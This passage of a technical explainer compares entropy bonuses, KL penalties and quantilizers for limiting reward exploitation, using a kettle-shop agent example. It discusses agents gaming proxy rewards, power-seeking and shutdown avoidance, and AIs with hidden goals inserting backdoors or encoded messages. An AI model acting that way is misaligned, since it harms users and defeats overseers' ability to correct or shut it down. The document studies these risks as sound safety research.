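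Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six methods, once each, and found that the ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, brought the smaller model's entropy close to zero a quarter of the way through training, but that model still solved 61% of the problems on the MATH500 benchmark. The larger model trained with GTPO solved 71%. In all 12 trained models, entropy per token was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones. Training could also become unstable with a method that protects entropy. With Clip-Cov, the larger model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% in 400 steps, as its answers ran on to the length limit without reaching a conclusion. The worry about lost variety did have some basis, because every trained model that they could assess used a narrower range of correct solution methods than before.

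*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy rose and fell repeatedly, and others in which learning was productive while entropy was low. It recommends against using a global entropy bonus to fix failing exploration.

Petrenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that models that kept more entropy during training scored higher at the end. The pattern was stronger on AppWorld than on mathematics. They suspected that the model's developers had already optimized it heavily for mathematics, whereas AppWorld required it to discover new skills. This would reconcile the two findings, since extra entropy would be worth having when there are better actions that the model hasn't found.

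### Robustness to errors in the reward

The case for robustness concerns what happens when the reward or the world differs from the one in training. Eysenbach and Levine took this up in their 2021 paper. Imagine that after the agent has settled on a policy, an adversary replaces the reward r with another reward r̃, chosen to hurt that policy as much as possible. Their theorem states that for a suitable limit on the adversary, and with α = 1, the worst result equals the entropy objective:

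min over r̃ of E[Σ r̃(s, a)] = E[Σ r(s, a)] + H(π),

where the sums run over the steps of the task and H(π) is the policy's total entropy. The adversary may choose any r̃ that satisfies

E[Σ log ∫ exp(r(s, a′) − r̃(s, a′)) da′] ≤ ε.

The adversary has a budget, ε, for lowering rewards, and larger cuts use up more of it. An agent that maximizes reward plus entropy is therefore preparing for the worst reward function within that budget.

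For a single decision with n actions, the integral becomes a sum, and the worst case for any budget works out as

E[r(a)] + H(π) − ε.

Changing the budget shifts this figure by the same amount for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. An adversary that leaves all the rewards alone still uses log n of the budget. With a budget of exactly log n, the worst case is E[r(a)] − KL(π‖u), because a policy's entropy equals log n minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy u. The uniform policy then loses the least, because the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others.

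Reward errors in practice are often lopsided, with one action scored far too generously. If the adversary lowers one action's reward by D and leaves the other n − 1 unchanged, it uses

log(e^D + n − 1)

of its budget. With three actions, this gives:

| Cut to one action's reward (D) | Budget used |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 5.01 |
| 104 | 104.00 |

The last row is the kettle agent's exploit, which has a proxy reward of 4 and a true utility of −100. A single action this bad exceeds any modest budget. The theorem still applies with a budget of 104, but its guarantee is then very weak. At α = 1, the best policy has an expected reward plus entropy of 4.17, so its guaranteed true utility is 4.17 − 104, or about −99.8, barely better than the −100 from offering the gift card to everyone. The agent actually offers it 84% of the time, for an expected true utility of −84.

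Small reward errors add less to the budget used when there are many actions. For the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained, which has 50,257 tokens, lowering one token's reward by 10 uses only 0.36 more of the budget than lowering none. Once D is well above log n, though, the total used is again about D.

A larger coefficient reduces the effect of each error, because the formula then contains D/α instead of D. At α = 100, the best guarantee for the kettle agent improves to −45, but its policy is almost uniform and it offers the gift card 34% of the time. The paper's appendix holds the budget at zero, and there the effect of temperature is the opposite, with a higher temperature covering fewer reward functions.

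Eysenbach and Levine tested the theorem on four simulated control tasks. Agents trained with and without the entropy term both earned high ordinary rewards, but only those trained with it did well under the worst-case reward, r − log π(a). The expected value of that reward is the entropy objective, so the test scored both groups on a quantity that only one had been trained to maximize.

### Robustness to a changed environment

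Their obstacle experiment is a more independent test. The researchers trained two policies to push a puck to a goal across an empty table with a simulated robot arm. One had an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and the other 0.00001, which is close to no bonus. They then placed a barrier of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, roughly halfway along the direct path and ran each policy 100 times. The policy with the larger bonus had learned many routes and often got round the barrier, while the other always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier.

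In another test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the shift in the hole's position that would most reduce each policy's performance. Both policies succeeded with small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the policy with the entropy bonus still succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

Training with an entropy bonus has a different effect from adding random noise to an ordinary policy. In a navigation task with costly areas near the start, the entropy-trained agent moved precisely past them and varied its route only later. Noise helped an ordinary agent get around a new obstacle, but also sent it into the costly areas. The entropy-trained agent could avoid those areas because the training reward penalized entering them. An entropy bonus alone doesn't steer an agent away from harms that the reward leaves out.

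Eysenbach and Levine also proved a bound for changes in the environment. To do well on a reward r when the environment changes, the agent must train on a different, more pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of r and a term for how unpredictable the next state is. They state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. The pessimistic reward is also hard to compute unless the environment is equally unpredictable everywhere.

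The size of the coefficient also matters. All the policies did well without a disturbance, but when the researchers knocked the puck aside in the middle of an attempt, only the policy with the largest coefficient withstood the larger knocks.

### Tasks that need precision

A large entropy coefficient hurts performance when only a narrow range of actions will work. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, ICML 2025) shows why with a small example. An agent first moves to one of two states and then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The agent should go to the good state and pick a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

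With an entropy bonus at α = 1, the agent goes to the bad state. The good state is worth about 1 + log 0.2, or −0.61, because the agent must keep its actions within a range of width 0.2. The bad state is worth −1 + log 2, or −0.31, because the agent can use the whole range, and the extra entropy outweighs the lost reward. More training doesn't help, because going to the bad state is optimal for this objective. Zhang and colleagues proved that adding states like these to any task can make the policy that is optimal with the entropy bonus earn the lowest possible reward, without changing the policy that earns the highest reward.

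On six simulated tasks, they then compared soft actor-critic (SAC), the maximum entropy algorithm described earlier, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that they used without the entropy objective.

| Task | What the agent controls | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A car following a path at speed | PPO |
| Quadrotor | The four rotors of a drone | PPO |
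| Opencat | The eight joints of a four-legged robot | PPO |
| Acrobot | The elbow of a two-part arm that must swing upright | SAC |
| Obstacle2D | A point that must get round a wall | SAC |
| Hopper | The joints of a hopping robot | SAC |

The drone task shows how much precision matters. SAC quickly learned to follow the path with a simplified model of flight but always failed with a realistic one, where PPO succeeded. In the vehicle task, when the car was about to leave its path, PPO braked and steered back, while SAC steered further away, towards states where many actions looked equally good.

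The same distortion helped in other tasks. In Hopper, the SAC agent leaned forward into a risky pose that looked worse at that stage of training but led to faster hopping later. In Obstacle2D, SAC found the way around the wall, while PPO got stuck.

SAC and PPO differ in more than their use of entropy, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that entropy caused the failures. To check, the researchers trained SAC with two estimates of each action's long-run value, one with future entropy and one without. When the two differed sharply, the agent used the estimate without entropy. This mostly corrected its behaviour in the vehicle and drone tasks. SAC's usual method of tuning a single temperature for the whole task helped in some of the precise tasks but didn't outperform PPO.

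## Why does randomness alone not make an agent safe?

An entropy bonus equally rewards every kind of departure from the action with the highest proxy reward, including harmful ones. It can still look like mild optimization because it stops the agent from always taking that action.

### Random choice is only as safe as the options

At high temperatures, an agent's rate of harm approaches the share of available actions that are harmful, which is why no bonus could bring the kettle agent's exploit rate below 33%. In a long task, even a small share is dangerous. If one action in 100 does irreversible damage, an agent that acts uniformly at random for 500 steps has a 99.3% chance of doing such damage at least once.

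A very high temperature makes an agent unlikely to carry out any long, exact plan. For example, an agent that presses 20 keys at random on a 50-key keyboard has about a 1 in 10^34 chance of typing any particular 20-character command. This protects against the many disasters that require such a plan, but useful work often requires one too and becomes equally unlikely.

This protection also disappears if the agent chooses at random among plans that it can carry out. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) compares turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. Random steering soon puts the car in a ditch, but a driver who picks a random destination could end up anywhere on the map. The kettle agent is more like that driver, because it can carry out every option on its list, including the gift-card offer.

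### A useful temperature still favours the exploit

As with the language model's large vocabulary, an engineer has to lower the temperature until the reward outweighs the number of useless actions. Suppose an agent has ten useful actions with a proxy reward of 1 and 990 useless ones with a reward of 0. To choose a useful action 99% of the time, it needs a temperature α of 0.109 or less.

If we add one exploit with a proxy reward of 1.25, it beats each useful action by only a quarter as much as the useful actions beat the useless ones. At α = 0.109, the exploit is still about ten times as likely as any single useful action, so the agent takes it half the time. If the exploit's proxy reward were 2, the agent would take it 99.9% of the time.

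Raising the temperature weakens the exploit's advantage, but the agent then chooses mostly useless actions. An anchor can avoid this trade-off, for example if the base policy is human behavior and people already choose a useful action 99% of the time and the exploit once in 10,000 times.

| Agent | Useful actions | Useless actions | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.109 | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
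| Entropy bonus, α = 0.25 | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

With an entropy bonus, the agent's competence has to come from the proxy reward, so the proxy must strongly influence its choices. If the agent instead starts from a competent base policy, the engineer can keep the temperature high and let the proxy make only small changes.

### Retargetability: why most goals favour the larger set

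Staying active and gathering resources are useful for many different goals, so a maximizer may resist shutdown whatever its goal is. Turner and Tadepalli used a property they call retargetability to prove that making an agent more random doesn't remove this tendency.

Write p(X | θ) for the probability that an agent brings about an outcome in the set X when its goal is θ. The goal could be a list of utilities, one for each outcome. The agent's way of deciding is retargetable from a set A to a set B if some fixed rearrangement φ of the utilities always turns a preference for A into a preference for B:

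if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ).

When n different rearrangements all do this and never lead to the same goal, at least n times as many of any goal's rearrangements favour B as favour A.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose going left leads to death by a ghost, while going right leads to a cherry or an apple. A contains only death, and B contains the two fruits. Give the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the cherry's produces a goal that favours the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's produces one that favours the apple. Each goal that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival.

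The table shows how often four kinds of agent survive. The softmax agent uses the policy that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus, with utility as the reward. The quantilizer uses a uniform base policy and q = 2/3, so it picks each of the two best outcomes with equal probability. Each row covers two of the six orders.

| Utility of death | Maximizer | Softmax, temperature 1 | Softmax, temperature 20 | Quantilizer, uniform base |
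|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 58% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 67% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 75% | 100% |

The average of every column is two-thirds, the same as for picking one of the three outcomes uniformly at random. Raising the temperature doesn't change this average, but it increases the number of goals that favour survival from four of the six to all six, because a very random agent's behaviour depends mostly on the number of outcomes and only a little on its goal.

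The general theorem covers softmax agents at any temperature and quantilizers with a uniform base policy. It also covers agents that choose randomly among all options above a threshold, and even agents that minimize utility. Turner and Tadepalli call the tendency power-seeking because Pac-Man can reach the larger set only by staying alive and keeping his options open.

A non-uniform base policy can break the symmetry behind the result. Suppose the base policy goes to the ghost 98% of the time and to each fruit 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double the probability of any outcome, so it survives at most 4% of the time, whatever its utility function. If being killed by the ghost represents shutting down on request, a designer might want this behaviour.

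#### Limits of the result

The theorem requires B to contain rearranged copies of A, and having more options isn't always enough. Suppose going right offered two gambles, one with a 60% chance of the cherry and a 40% chance of the apple, and the other with the odds reversed. Suppose also that the cherry, the apple and death have utilities of 10, 8 and 0 in some order. A maximizer chooses death when it is worth 10, and also when it is worth 8, because the better gamble is then worth only 6. It therefore chooses death under four of the six possible orders, although there are more ways to survive.

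The result is also a count of goals and doesn't establish which goal an agent will have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. He is criticising an earlier theorem by Turner and others, but he thinks many of his points extend to later versions. In one thought experiment, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. But a capable agent might see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. The number of states would then be a poor guide to its behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

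A similar dispute concerns trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent in a situation it never met in training. If a reward function favours shutdown there, swapping its rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can keep revisiting gives a function that favours staying active, provided the agent cares enough about the future. If all the reward functions that fit the training data are equally likely, most agents will avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that they aren't equally likely, because agents apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either.

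Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build AI that seeks power over the world. They also list cases where the results give no cause for concern, such as an agent that shares human interests.

Thorstad's objections weaken the prediction about which goals training will produce, but they don't show that randomness makes an agent safe. They assume that the agent has learned sensible values and acts on them, and a high temperature makes its actions depend less on those values. At a high enough temperature, a softmax agent would spend most of its time in Dreamland simply because Dreamland has so many states.

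### Entropy over time rewards staying active

When training adds up the entropy of every step in a task, the bonus itself gives the agent a reason to keep going. Suppose an agent can either stop at once or continue for T more steps, with n actions to choose from at each step. Nothing it does earns any reward. Let V(k) be the largest total bonus that it can expect with k steps left. The uniform policy earns the most at each step, so

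V(k) = α log n + V(k − 1), with V(0) = 0.

Continuing is therefore worth αT log n, while stopping is worth 0. In the solution for the entropy bonus, stopping has a weight of exp(0) = 1, and continuing has a weight of exp(αT log n / α) = n^T. This gives

π(stop) = 1/(1 + n^T).

The temperature cancels out of the formula, so an agent with two actions and ten steps stops with probability 1/1,025, however small the bonus is. The formula also follows from counting, since with n actions and T steps there is one way to stop and n^T ways to continue, and the agent gives them all equal probability.

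With a KL penalty and no reward, the best possible total is zero, which the agent gets by copying the base policy. Stopping and continuing are then both worth 0, so their weights are π0(stop) and π0(continue), and

π(stop) = π0(stop).

If the staff end half of their chats at this point, the anchored agent does too. But the KL penalty removes only the incentive to continue that comes from entropy, so if continuing earns proxy reward, the anchored agent will also continue more often than the staff.

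A reward for stopping can offset the bonus, but the reward needed rises with the temperature α. Stopping becomes as likely as continuing when its reward is αT log n. In the example with two actions and ten steps, that is 0.69 points at α = 0.1 and 69 points at α = 10. The effect depends on training that credits each action with the entropy of later choices, as maximum entropy methods do. If training counted only the entropy of the current choice, the agent with no reward would stop half the time.

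#### Agents that pursue only entropy

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) bases a theory of behaviour on this incentive. Its agents have no outside reward and maximize the entropy of their future paths. They avoid states that they can never leave and where they have only one action, because those states offer no future entropy. The researchers describe this avoidance as an implicit survival instinct.

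Their equations allow for discounting, which makes each step count for less than the one before. If the agent could continue forever with two actions at each step, and each step counted for 90% of the previous one, the equations would give a 1 in 513 chance of stopping.

In one simulation, an agent moved around four rooms, each with food in a corner. It used one unit of energy per step and died when it had none left. The agent's only goal was to maximize entropy, and it stored energy at the food and then explored all four rooms. When its energy ran low, it headed for the food almost deterministically. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that such behaviour comes from maximizing total entropy over the long term, which balances the pull towards the most random action at each step. Mylonas (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active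 Inference*, extended the theory to agents that can't observe everything around them, and found that they too switch between seeking food and exploring.

A random walker in the four rooms died before it had seen much of them. With no reward, an agent with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy would behave the same way, since copying that policy makes the penalty zero.

#### The same incentive in ordinary training

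Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, found the effect in agents that had a task. In their simplest test, an agent moved along a chain of five positions and lost 0.05 points per step until it reached the end. At α = 0.2, acting randomly initially earned a bonus of about 0.14 per step, for a net gain of about 0.09. The agent made almost no progress because finishing would have ended the bonus. When the algorithm tuned α during training, the agent learned to finish, but more slowly than agents without this problem.

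They also trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk. The robot lost 100 points if it fell, and a fall ended the episode. Partway through training, it learned to do the splits and stay on the ground without moving forward, so its episodes ran to the 1,600-step limit. The bonus later shrank almost to nothing, but the robot took a long time to stop doing this.

Yu, Zhang and Xu tested two remedies. One leaves entropy out of the estimate of an action's long-run value and uses it only when updating the policy. The other subtracts the average bonus, so that a typical step earns no extra reward. Agents trained with either remedy did well on the chain and learned to walk sooner than agents trained with the standard method.

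The incentive to avoid stopping comes from how the designer scores the time after stopping. Algorithms usually score it as zero, but a designer could credit the agent with the αT log n that it gave up. The agent with no reward would then stop half the time. The incentive can also reverse when actions are continuous, because entropy can then be negative. Yu, Zhang and Xu point out that an agent with negative entropy tends to end its task too early. Since this entropy depends on the action's units, switching from millimetres to metres could turn an agent that avoids stopping into one that seeks it.

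### Entropy from variation that doesn't matter

Entropy counts all differences between outputs, including those that nobody cares about. *Unexploitable search*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a coding agent that raises its entropy by varying variable names, which makes the code no safer.

Suppose an agent can choose between a sound design and one with a hidden security flaw, and both pass the tests. Each program has ten variables, and each variable can have any of 100 names. Choosing the names at random gives 46.1 nats of entropy, and choosing the design at random adds at most 0.69. An agent that always includes the flaw can therefore reach 98.5% of the maximum entropy. If the entropy target is 46 nats, the agent can meet it without ever writing the sound design.

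At the exact optimum, the agent would also vary the design, but how often it chose each design would depend on the number of versions, as with the eight gift cards. If the flawed design needed one extra variable, it would have 100 times as many versions, and the agent would choose it 99% of the time. According to the post, finding the optimum is probably intractable in most cases, so the optimum's properties offer little assurance about a trained agent.

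### Where randomness does help

Randomness can still make a system safer when a designer has a reason to vary a particular choice.

#### Unpredictability against an adversary

Suppose the kettle shop receives two refund claims, one for £90 and one for £10, and has time to check only one. A fraudster knows the shop's policy and will fake whichever claim has the higher expected payoff. If the shop checks the larger claim with probability p, faking it pays 90(1 − p) on average and faking the smaller one pays 10p. The best policy makes these two payoffs equal, so p = 0.9.

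| Chance of checking the £90 claim | Entropy (nats) | Fraudster's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | £45 |
| 90% | 0.33 | £9 |
| 100% | 0 | £10 |

A little randomness works better than a fixed policy, but choosing uniformly at random is far worse than either. The shop randomizes only which claim to check, with probabilities based on the sums at stake. It has no reason to randomize whether it pays an honest customer.

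#### Random choice among equally good solutions

*Unexploitable search* discusses a more ambitious use of randomness. When many solutions to a task score equally well, an AI with a hidden goal could consistently pick the ones that serve that goal. It might add a small vulnerability to each program or leave an encoded message for later. If the AI instead sampled uniformly from the high-scoring solutions, a hidden goal couldn't influence the choice. Suppose one in 1,000 correct programs contains a backdoor. Uniform sampling would produce a backdoor 0.1% of the time, while an AI with a hidden goal of inserting backdoors could include one every time.

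To avoid rewarding trivial variation, the post proposes a game between Alice and Bob. Bob secretly picks a test for "evil" outputs, then Alice writes a solution. Alice wins if her solution passes. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar-scoring solution that passes. Since Alice doesn't know the test, she has to spread her answers out. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose uniformly among the high-scoring solutions. If every bad solution has a good one near it with a similar score, at least half of her answers will be good.

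The proposal limits Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe, and those tests determine which differences count. A short prompt can't specify an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice gains nothing from choosing random names.

In the comments, one reader objected that an AI producing harmful output half the time is far from safe. The game might push a well-behaved Alice towards harm, because Bob could use the opposite of a sensible test. A defender of the post replied that harmful solutions are rare and hard to combine, so forcing Alice to spread out should stop her pursuing one hidden aim across many tasks. But he doubted that the game could keep the total probability of harm low when a single failure would be catastrophic.

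The critic preferred an anchor. He would ask people to continue the AI's work from various points, train a model to imitate them, and penalize the AI's KL divergence from that model. The defender replied that this would limit the AI to human ability and require a continuing supply of human work.

#### Random choice between shorter and longer runs

Elliott Thornley and co-authors proposed using random choice to make agents less likely to resist shutdown, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). The agent should do its task well for however long it runs, without preferring a longer run to a shorter one. In his account of later work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), Thorstad gives the measure that they call Neutrality:

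Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log2 Pr(L = l),

where L is the length of the run. This is the entropy formula with logarithms to base 2, applied to run lengths instead of actions. A separate measure, Usefulness, compares the agent's result with the best possible result for a run of the same length. The training method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, aims to produce high Neutrality. Cullen and colleagues' agents came close to the maximum on both measures in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown.

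Thorstad gives an example in which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. A fully neutral agent chooses each length half the time. Now suppose an agent could pick either length directly and then had four free moves at each step. With no reward, an entropy bonus on its moves would make it choose the longer run 98.5% of the time, because there are 1,024 five-step paths and only 16 two-step ones. The same entropy formula can therefore make an agent indifferent to shutdown or strongly averse to it, depending on whether the formula is applied to run lengths or to moves.

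Thorstad objects that Neutrality reduces performance. If a short run yields one coin and a long one yields 100, a neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, while an agent that always presses the button to delay shutdown collects 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of Usefulness doesn't capture this loss. The neutral agent also still delays its shutdown half the time in these tests. A designer who wanted it to shut down on request every time would need something other than an even choice between run lengths.

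## What does anchoring to a trusted policy guarantee?

If people know that a base policy rarely does harm, they can limit the harm from a trained agent by limiting how far it departs from that policy. They don't need to know which actions are harmful or where the proxy reward is wrong. The strength of the protection depends on the kind of anchor. The quantilizer's guarantee is the easiest to prove.

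Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The suggested base policy weighted actions by how likely a person is to take them.

A quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q. If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability above the cut-off counts. The quantilizer then divides the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. With q = 1, this gives the base policy. As q approaches zero, it gives the highest-scoring action that the base policy ever takes.

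Each action above the cut-off now has a probability of π0(a)/q, the action at the cut-off has at most that, and the rest have zero. Writing Q for the quantilizer's policy, this means that for every action

Q(a) ≤ π0(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The proof works for any c, so the designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful.

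The same cap helps with a known weakness of agents that only have to reach a certain score. Such an agent might reach it by building a maximizer and handing it the job. If people would do that once in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most once in 100,000.

### The kettle agent as a quantilizer

In the three-action example, the exploit and the better job have the highest proxy rewards, and together they make up exactly a tenth of the staff's behaviour. With q = 0.1, the agent never does the ordinary job, and it is ten times as likely as the staff to take each of the other two actions.

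| q | Ordinary job | Better job | Exploit | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the staff) | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 0.02% | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.90 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 90% | 10% | −8.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −100 |

At q = 0.1 the agent gets 1.90 of a possible 2. The example is favorable to the agent because the cut-off falls just below the better job, and a shop wouldn't know in advance where to put the cut-off. But a wide range of values works here, since any q from about 0.011 up to 1 does better than copying the staff.

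In this example, a KL penalty does much worse than the quantilizer at any temperature. The best temperature, about 1.8, gives an expected true utility of 1.11. The KL penalty raises the exploit's weight by a larger factor than the better job's, because the exploit has the higher proxy reward. The quantilizer uses the proxy only to decide which actions to keep, and it multiplies both weights by ten, so the better job stays 999 times as likely as the exploit, as it was for the staff.

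### Why the quantilizer is optimal, and under what assumptions

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems for agents that learn from human demonstrations. Carey writes true utility as the sum of the proxy reward, U, and a hidden part, I, that the designer left out. For the kettle agent, I is −104 for the exploit and zero for the other two actions.

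The theorems need two assumptions about I. Its average under the base policy must be at least −k, so people may forget to write something into the reward, but their own behaviour must mostly take it into account. And I must never exceed some limit c for any action. If c is zero, the proxy can overstate an action's value but never understate it, and the guarantee is

expected true utility of Q ≥ expected U under Q − k/q.

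The staff's average hidden loss is 0.0001 × 104, or 0.0104. At q = 0.1 the expected proxy reward is 2.002, so the guarantee is 2.002 − 0.0104/0.1, or 1.898. The agent gets exactly this amount because all of the hidden loss lies in an action above the cut-off.

For any policy that uses only the base policy's actions, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good. Suppose a policy makes some action L times as likely as the base policy does, and that this is its largest likelihood ratio. An adversary can put all the hidden loss on that action, so that the base policy still loses only k on average while the new policy loses kL. A quantilizer with q = 1/L also loses at most kL. It earns at least as much proxy reward, because it makes the highest-scoring actions L times as likely as the base policy does before it uses any others.

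The best choice of q depends on k, so the theorem alone doesn't determine it. For the kettle shop, q = 0.1 has the best guarantee if k is between 0.0002 and 0.1002. If the staff might be losing more than 0.1002 points per complaint in ways that the ratings don't measure, the shop does better to copy the staff exactly. Choosing q therefore requires an estimate of how much unseen harm the base policy does.

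If c is above zero, the guarantee drops by a further (1 − q)c/q, because some of the staff's actions may then have hidden benefits that can offset larger hidden losses in the average. If c is 1 point, the guarantee at q = 0.1 falls by 9 points, to −7.1.

### Why an entropy bonus can't give this guarantee

Carey also shows that if a policy uses even one action that the base policy never takes, its true utility can be arbitrarily bad. The base policy's average harm doesn't depend on actions it never takes, so the assumption about k allows any amount of hidden loss from them.

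An entropy bonus leads to this case because its best policy gives some probability to every available action. If the staff had never offered a gift card, neither a quantilizer nor an agent with a KL penalty would offer one, but the entropy agent at α = 2 would still offer it 63% of the time.

When the staff do take the exploit once in 10,000 complaints, the entropy agent takes it about 6,300 times as often. The entropy bonus also caps how much likelier an action can become, but relative to the uniform policy. With proxy rewards that span 3 points and α = 2, no action becomes more than exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as likely as under uniform choice. The uniform policy has an expected hidden loss of about 35 points, so the cap limits the agent's expected loss to 155 points. That limit is no help, because an agent that took the exploit every time would lose only 104 points.

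Randomness contributes to the quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose the staff answer a complaint in a million equally likely wordings. An agent that always sends the same one makes it a million times as likely, and if that wording contains the hidden harm, the expected harm also rises a million times. Carey made this point about algorithms that add a score for imitation to the proxy reward and then pick the single best action. With a continuous range of actions, their losses have no limit. The agent has to spread its choices out in the base policy's proportions.

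### When copying or maximizing has the better guarantee

The quantilizer's guarantee requires an upper limit on how far the proxy understates an action's value. Carey worked out what happens without one.

In the first case, hidden benefits have no limit, but hidden losses never exceed some amount. A maximizer is then guaranteed at least its proxy reward minus that amount. A copy of the base policy is guaranteed at least the base policy's proxy reward minus k. Carey proved that no other policy can guarantee more than the larger of these two. If hidden losses in the kettle shop couldn't exceed 1 point, the maximizer's guarantee would be 4 − 1, or 3, and the shop should use it. If they could reach 104 points, its guarantee would be −100, and copying the staff would be better, with a guarantee of 1.09.

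If hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unbounded, only an exact copy of the base policy has any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the base policy does and another action less often. An adversary can assign a huge loss to the first action and a huge benefit to the second, so that they cancel out on average under the base policy. The new policy then gets more of the loss and less of the benefit.

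This is plausible. Suppose the standard repair script tells customers to unplug the kettle first, which prevents house fires but does nothing for the ratings. The staff follow the script 90% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never follows it, and the proof above doesn't account for the resulting fires. MIRI mentions a related limit, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. They also behave poorly in repeated games.

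The guarantee therefore suits tasks where the designer can be fairly sure that low-scoring actions have no hidden value. It also depends on the base policy being trustworthy.

### What a limit on KL divergence allows

A KL limit bounds the average log likelihood ratio, while a quantilizer bounds the ratio for every action. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that with a KL penalty, very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely. This holds only if the divergence is small.

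Consider any event, such as "the agent does something illegal". Let b be its probability under the base policy and p its probability under the new policy, and let K be the KL divergence between the two policies. Sorting all actions into two groups, those that belong to the event and those that don't, can only reduce the divergence. Hence

p log(p/b) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − b)] ≤ K.

The left side equals p log(1/b), plus (1 − p) log[1/(1 − b)], minus the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. The middle term is never negative, and the entropy is at most log 2. Leaving out the middle term and replacing the entropy with log 2 gives

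p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/b).

This short proof is from Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, who use it for lower bounds in statistics.

For an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, log(1/b) is 13.8, so a divergence limit of 10 nats bounds the event's probability at 10.69/13.8, or 77%. A quantilizer's log likelihood ratio never exceeds log(1/q), so neither does its divergence. With q = exp(−10), its divergence can reach 10 nats, but it can multiply the event's probability by at most about 22,000, to 2.2%.

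| KL divergence (nats) | KL limit, from the formula | KL limit, exact maximum | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% | 2.2% |

The agent can reach the exact maximum in the third column by causing the event with probability p and otherwise behaving just like the base policy, so that all of its allowed divergence comes from one kind of departure. Because the divergence contains the logarithm of the probability ratio, making an event a million times as likely adds only 13.8 nats each time the agent causes it.

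A KL limit would have to be about 0.08 nats to keep the probability of the one-in-a-million event below 1%. A quantilizer can give the same guarantee while diverging from the base policy by up to 9.2 nats. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues held their model at 10 nats when they trained it to write cheerful prose.

#### The cap on the best policy under a KL penalty

These figures describe the worst policy within a KL limit. Training with a KL penalty aims at one particular policy, which also has a cap on its likelihood ratios. By the formula for that policy, the ratio for an action is exp(r(a)/β) divided by the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy. The numerator is at most exp(r_max/β) and the average is at least exp(r_min/β), so

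π(a)/π0(a) ≤ exp[(r_max − r_min)/β].

For the kettle agent, the range is 3 points. At β = 2, the cap is 4.5, and the exploit becomes 4.2 times as likely. A quantilizer with the same cap has q = 0.22 and an expected true utility of 1.40, compared with 1.11 for the KL penalty. At β = 0.2, the cap is over 3 million, so it guarantees nothing for an action that the staff take once in 10,000 times.

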